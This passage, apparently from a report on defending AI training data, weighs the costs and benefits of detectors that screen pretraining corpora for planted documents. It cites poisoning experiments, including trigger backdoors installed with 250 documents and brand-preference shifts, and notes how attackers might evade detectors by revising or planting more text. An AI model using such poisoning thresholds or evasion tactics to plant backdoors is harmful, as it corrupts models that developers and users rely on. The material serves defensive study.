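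*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the more general rule behind this, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. In one example, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing an honest one costs it $20. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $100 payment only when it is above about 15%. Similarly, a developer can demand higher precision on subjects where losing a document does more harm.

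Elkan also warns against measuring gains and losses from different baselines, an error he found in the costs published with a set of German loan data. The same error would be easy to make here, by counting a gain for each seeded document the detector removes and a loss for each one it misses. The missed documents would have been in an unscreened corpus anyway, so a miss is not a loss relative to that baseline.

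A simpler form of the rule is to act if the odds that a flagged document is seeded exceed *L*/*G*. The example detector's odds at each seeding level therefore determine how large *G* must be relative to *L*.

| Seeded documents | Precision | *G* must exceed *L* by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.002% | 53,000 |
| 120,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 12 million | 47% | 1.1 |

A detector's score can mislead a developer who applies this rule. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of seeded and legitimate documents gives a document a 99% chance of being seeded. Elkan's correction for a change in base rate lowers that to about 0.1% when only 1 document in 100,000 is seeded. A developer with a break-even precision of 0.1% should therefore act only on scores above 99%. The correction assumes that real seeded documents look like those in the training set.

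Strictly, the rule applies to each document's own probability. Deleting a batch can do more good than harm on average even if it would have been better to keep the least suspicious documents.

### When to ignore the alarm

Researchers on computer intrusion worked out similar rules for alarms. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, assume that an administrator always chooses the cheaper of responding and not responding. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, and with a missed intrusion costing *C* times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost of each event is:

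min(*C* × (1 − *r*) × *b*, (1 − *f*) × (1 − *b*)) + min(*C* × *r* × *b*, *f* × (1 − *b*))

The first half covers events without an alarm, and the second covers those with one. In each half, "min" is the smaller of the cost of doing nothing and the cost of responding.

They applied this to a detector modelled on results from a 1998 test, with the cost ratio *C* set at 500. If fewer than about 7 events in 100 million are intrusions, the administrator should ignore every alarm. If more than 0.7% of events are intrusions, the administrator should treat every event as one. For a training corpus, that would mean discarding a whole source unread. With the same cost ratio, the example detector's lower limit would be about 2 seeded documents in a million. The middle seeding level is above that limit, and the lowest is far below it.

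Adding a second detector lowers the minimum base rate at which alarms are worth acting on. Ulvila and Gaffney combined their detector with one that was worse at every setting, and responded only when both raised an alarm. This lowered the minimum to about 4 in 100 billion. They assumed that the two detectors made independent errors, which is doubtful for detectors of seeded text. A detector with no false positives has no minimum, since its alarms are worth acting on however rare intrusions are. A search for a known and unusual trigger phrase has almost no false positives.

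Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, turn the choice of threshold into a graph. They plot a detector's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold, then draw straight lines joining points of equal expected cost. In the terms used above, the slope of these lines is:

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*L* / *G*)

The best threshold is where the curve touches the highest line. As seeding becomes rarer, the lines get steeper and the best threshold gets stricter. If seeding is rare enough, the best point is the corner of the graph where the detector flags nothing, so the detector isn't worth running.

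Cárdenas and colleagues also consider attackers who can change how often they attack, evade the detector or set off false alarms on purpose. They recommend choosing the detector with the lowest expected cost against the worst such attacker. Which attacker is worst depends on the measure, because precision is lowest when attacks are as rare as possible, while expected cost is usually highest when they are as frequent as possible. A developer who judged detectors only by precision would therefore worry most about the smallest campaigns.

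A policy can also fall between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long to wait before acting on an alarm about a user. The site rule described earlier, which requires five flagged pages, similarly delays action until there is more evidence.

### The full cost condition

Running a detector also costs computing, and sometimes human review. Let *F* be the fixed cost of running it and *k* the cost of reviewing one flagged document. Then:

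net value = (seeded documents removed × *G*) − (legitimate documents removed × *L*) − (documents reviewed × *k*) − *F*

The detector is worth running if the net value is above zero. If the developer deletes every flagged document, dividing by the number of flags gives the required precision:

precision > (*L* + *k* + *F* / number of flags) / (*G* + *L*)

Here *k* would include any cost of handling a flag before deletion. If reviewers overrule some flags, the developer needs the longer formula, because every reviewed document costs *k* but only those wrongly confirmed also cost *L*.

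The fixed cost of computing matters only when a developer is deciding whether to run the detector, and it is no reason to ignore the flags afterward.

### A worked case

The following case uses the lowest seeding level, where precision is worst. The dollar values of the text and the harm are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the training run | $500 million | Assumed |
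| Losing 0.1% of the text | $500,000, or about 4 cents a document | Assumes value in proportion to volume |
| Seeded documents | 250 | Lowest seeding level |
| Harm averted if the attack fails | $10 million | Assumed |
| Computing | $330,000 | Earlier estimate for an 8-billion-parameter detector |
| Human review | None | The developer deletes every flagged document |

The example detector removes 225 of the 250 seeded documents. The remaining 25 are too few to install the trigger, so the developer avoids the full $10 million of harm. The lost text and the computing together cost $830,000, which leaves a net gain of about $9.2 million even though the detector's precision is only 0.002%.

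Dividing $10 million by 225 gives a *G* of about $44,000. The break-even precision, including computing costs, is then about 0.00016%, a twelfth of the detector's actual precision. The loss per document may also be less than four cents, since topic filters have removed far more text from training corpora with little effect on models' general benchmark scores.

The $10 million figure is the most doubtful because it applies only if the attack is certain to be in the corpus. If the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that it is, the expected benefit is only $100,000 and screening has a net cost of $730,000. Screening breaks even at a chance of about 8%, or less than 0.1% for an attack that would do $1 billion of harm. Nobody has measured either the chance or the harm.

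The result also changes if all the false positives fall on one scarce subject. After computing costs, $9.67 million of benefit remains to cover the loss of 12 million documents. The detector no longer pays if each document is worth more than roughly 80 cents, about 19 times the average. In the earlier example, where legitimate writing about AI makes up 0.5% of the corpus, the 12 million documents would be a fifth of that writing. Losing a fifth of it might do more than about $10 million of damage to a $500 million model if the developer cares a lot about what the model learns about AI.

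Review becomes worthwhile as documents become more valuable. Suppose reviewers cost 33 cents a document and confirm 70% of the seeded documents and 1% of the legitimate ones, as assumed earlier. They leave about 92 seeded documents in the corpus, just under the 100 that failed to install a trigger.

| Value of a legitimate document | Net value if the developer deletes every flagged document | Net value if the developer deletes only what reviewers confirm |
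|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | $9.2 million | $5.7 million |
| 34 cents | $5.6 million | $5.6 million |
| 80 cents | about zero | $5.6 million |
| $2 | −$14.3 million | $5.4 million |

If a document is worth 4 cents, review costs eight times as much as the text it saves is worth. Review becomes the better choice when a document is worth more than about 34 cents, at least for seeded text that reviewers can recognise, such as gibberish.

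### Cheaper and harsher responses

Hiding one passage instead of deleting the whole document reduces *L*. If the passage is 50 tokens long, a false positive removes only a twenty-fifth of an average document. Screening would then be worthwhile as long as a document on the scarce subject was worth no more than about $20, instead of 80 cents. But the gibberish in the trigger experiments averaged 650 tokens, and hiding passages of that length would raise the limit only to about $1.50.

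Down-weighting is less helpful, because it reduces *G* as well as *L*. It lowers the break-even precision only if it removes a smaller share of honest text's value than of planted text's effect. That is plausible for a document that would otherwise appear seven times, because a model probably learns less from the seventh reading than from the first. But later readings of planted text may also have less effect.

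A harsher response needs higher precision. Glarou and Jaggi trained the model to predict medical text badly, using the most medical of the documents they had removed. This made the removed knowledge much harder to restore by further training. If a developer did the same with flagged documents at the middle seeding level, more than 99% of the text would be legitimate, and the model would get worse at predicting legitimate text.

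### The recall condition

The worked case divides the $10 million evenly among the 225 documents removed, but their real value depends on how many stay behind. If an attack works only when enough planted documents remain, screening stops it only if:

recall > 1 − (documents the attack needs / documents planted)

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. They didn't test numbers in between, so the table gives the recall needed for each.

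| Documents planted | Recall needed to leave fewer than 250 | Recall needed to leave fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 2,500 | 90% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 120,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% |

With 10,000 planted documents, the example detector removes 9,000 and leaves 1,000, four times as many as the attack needs. Its precision is 0.075%, forty times its precision with 250 planted documents. But the benefit falls from $10 million to nothing, and the developer still spends $830,000.

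A stricter threshold has the same problem. The strict setting described earlier, with 9% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, is ten times as precise as the normal one, but it would leave about 227 of 250 planted documents in the corpus, which is probably enough for the attack to work. The cost formulas for intrusion alarms favour stricter settings as attacks become rarer, but they count each intrusion as a separate loss, which is a poor model of an attack that depends on the combined effect of many documents.

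The developer doesn't know how many documents an attacker has planted. If the attack needs 250, a detector with 90% recall changes the outcome only when the attacker has planted between 250 and about 2,500. With fewer, the attack fails even without the detector, and with more, enough documents get past the detector for the attack to succeed. The developer should therefore multiply the $10 million by the chance that the number planted falls in that range.

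Screening also means an attacker must plant 1 / (1 − recall) times as much text to get the same amount past the detector, which is ten times as much at 90% recall and a hundred times at 99%.

### Thresholds for triggers, gradual effects for beliefs

The evidence for a threshold is reasonably good for hidden triggers. Souly and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present, and fitted a formula to the results. With *β* poisoned examples among *n* in total, it is:

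attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

For *n* = 10,000, the formula gives a success rate of 1% with 5 poisoned examples, 11% with 10, 55% with 20 and 86% with 50. The rate rises steeply in the middle of the range, and only there does removing a few examples make a large difference. Removing 90% of the poisoned examples would cut the success rate from 86% to 1% if there were 50 to begin with, but if there were 500, 50 would remain and the rate would still be 86%.

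The researchers caution that several formulas would fit their data about equally well. The poisoned examples were also used in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, so the numbers don't carry over to pretraining. The shape of the curve may be similar, since the pretraining attacks failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250.

Beliefs seem to shift gradually. In their brand experiments, Graf and colleagues varied the share of planted text by factors of ten, so we can roughly estimate the effect of removing 90% of it. The table gives the shift in brand preference before instruction tuning, in percentage points.

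| Model | Planted share before and after removal | Shift before and after | Reduction in the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% to 0.01% | 18.6 to 9.5 | 49% |
| 65 million | 0.01% to 0.001% | 9.5 to 3.0 | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% to 0.01% | 19.0 to 18.7 | 2% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% to 0.001% | 18.7 to 11.2 | 40% |

Removing some of the planted text helps, but less than proportionally. The effect of planted text levels off as the amount increases, so removing it from a heavily seeded corpus changes little until most of it is gone. *G* is therefore higher for the last documents removed than for the first.

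This could make screening disappointing even at the middle seeding level. The 12,000 seeded documents that the example detector misses contain 15 million tokens, almost three times the amount that shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.7 points. The experiments can't show whether the effect depends on the number of planted tokens or on their share of the corpus. If it depends on the number, removing the other 90% would hardly reduce it. If it depends on the share, the remaining tokens would make up 0.0001% of the corpus, a tenth of the lowest share that the researchers tested.

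### The case that screening is futile

The most serious objection is that the example detector may not exist. The best text detector in the earlier comparison had 39% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.3%. It would miss about 153 of 250 seeded documents and discard 156 million legitimate ones. At 4 cents per document, the lost text would cost $6.5 million, and the attack might still work. A developer who already knew of the campaign could probably do better, but the objection is hard to answer when the campaign is unknown.

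An attacker can get past even a good detector by revising drafts until they pass, or by planting more of them. The attacker would need about 250,000 posts to place 10,000 comments in the corpus, according to the earlier workload estimate. A developer who raises recall in response has to accept more false positives, many of them probably on the subject the attacker chose.

These arguments are weaker against attackers who don't know about the detector or can't easily publish more. They are also weaker if a large campaign is easier to find by other means, such as pooling evidence by site. Even so, high measured recall on planted test documents isn't enough to justify the $10 million benefit in the worked case.

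### The case for filtering generously

Supporters of screening can point out that developers already discard most of what they crawl. In the worked case, lost text and computing come to 0.17% of the training budget, a small amount to spend on protection against an attack that might be expensive or embarrassing. Rathi and Radford report that most leading AI companies already use basic data filtering as part of their safety work.

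Experience with topic filters supports the claim that the lost text would barely matter, but it is weaker evidence that filtering would stop seeding, because unwanted topics are more common and easier to recognise than planted text. A topic filter's mistakes can also be partly useful, since a wrongly removed biology article may contain some of the unwanted knowledge, whereas the developer gains nothing when a seeding detector removes a sincere car review.

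The two sides disagree less about precision than they seem to. Low precision is acceptable if false positives are spread widely. The remaining objections are that the detector may miss too much of the planted text and that its mistakes may damage one subject. Better precision would help only with the second.

### Spending on post-training or provenance

A developer could spend the money on post-training instead, which doesn't require finding the planted documents. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger early in the fine-tuning of their 8-billion-parameter model, then continued with clean examples. After 100,000 clean examples, the trigger almost never worked, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean examples weren't aimed at the trigger, so a developer could use this method without knowing what an attacker had planted.

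Training aimed at the planted behaviour works faster. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the effect. Using at least 100 examples brought the trigger's success rate below 30%, though not to zero. A developer would have to know or guess the planted behaviour to write such examples.

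These results come from triggers planted during fine-tuning, and those planted during pretraining may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues' trigger for producing gibberish survived post-training, but their trigger for obeying harmful requests mostly did not. Souly and colleagues cite research in which triggers survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

Post-training reduces the value of screening but may not eliminate it. In the worked case, screening breaks even when it averts 8.3% of the $10 million. It would still pay unless post-training had at least a 92% chance of stopping the attack on its own. Nobody can yet give that probability for a commercial model.

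A developer can filter by provenance, meaning where a text came from. If this closes a route completely, the recall condition doesn't apply to that route. Suppose the developer drops the 41 million pages in the example corpus where anyone can comment without an account. At 4 cents a page, this costs $1.7 million, about twice the cost of running the example detector and losing the text it flags. But it removes every comment planted on those pages, whether there are 250 or 10,000. If there are 10,000, dropping the pages gains about $8.3 million, while running the detector loses $830,000.

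Dropping the pages is not worthwhile if each is worth more than about 24 cents. A developer would still need a detector, or a list of known campaigns, to catch seeders who publish on their own sites.
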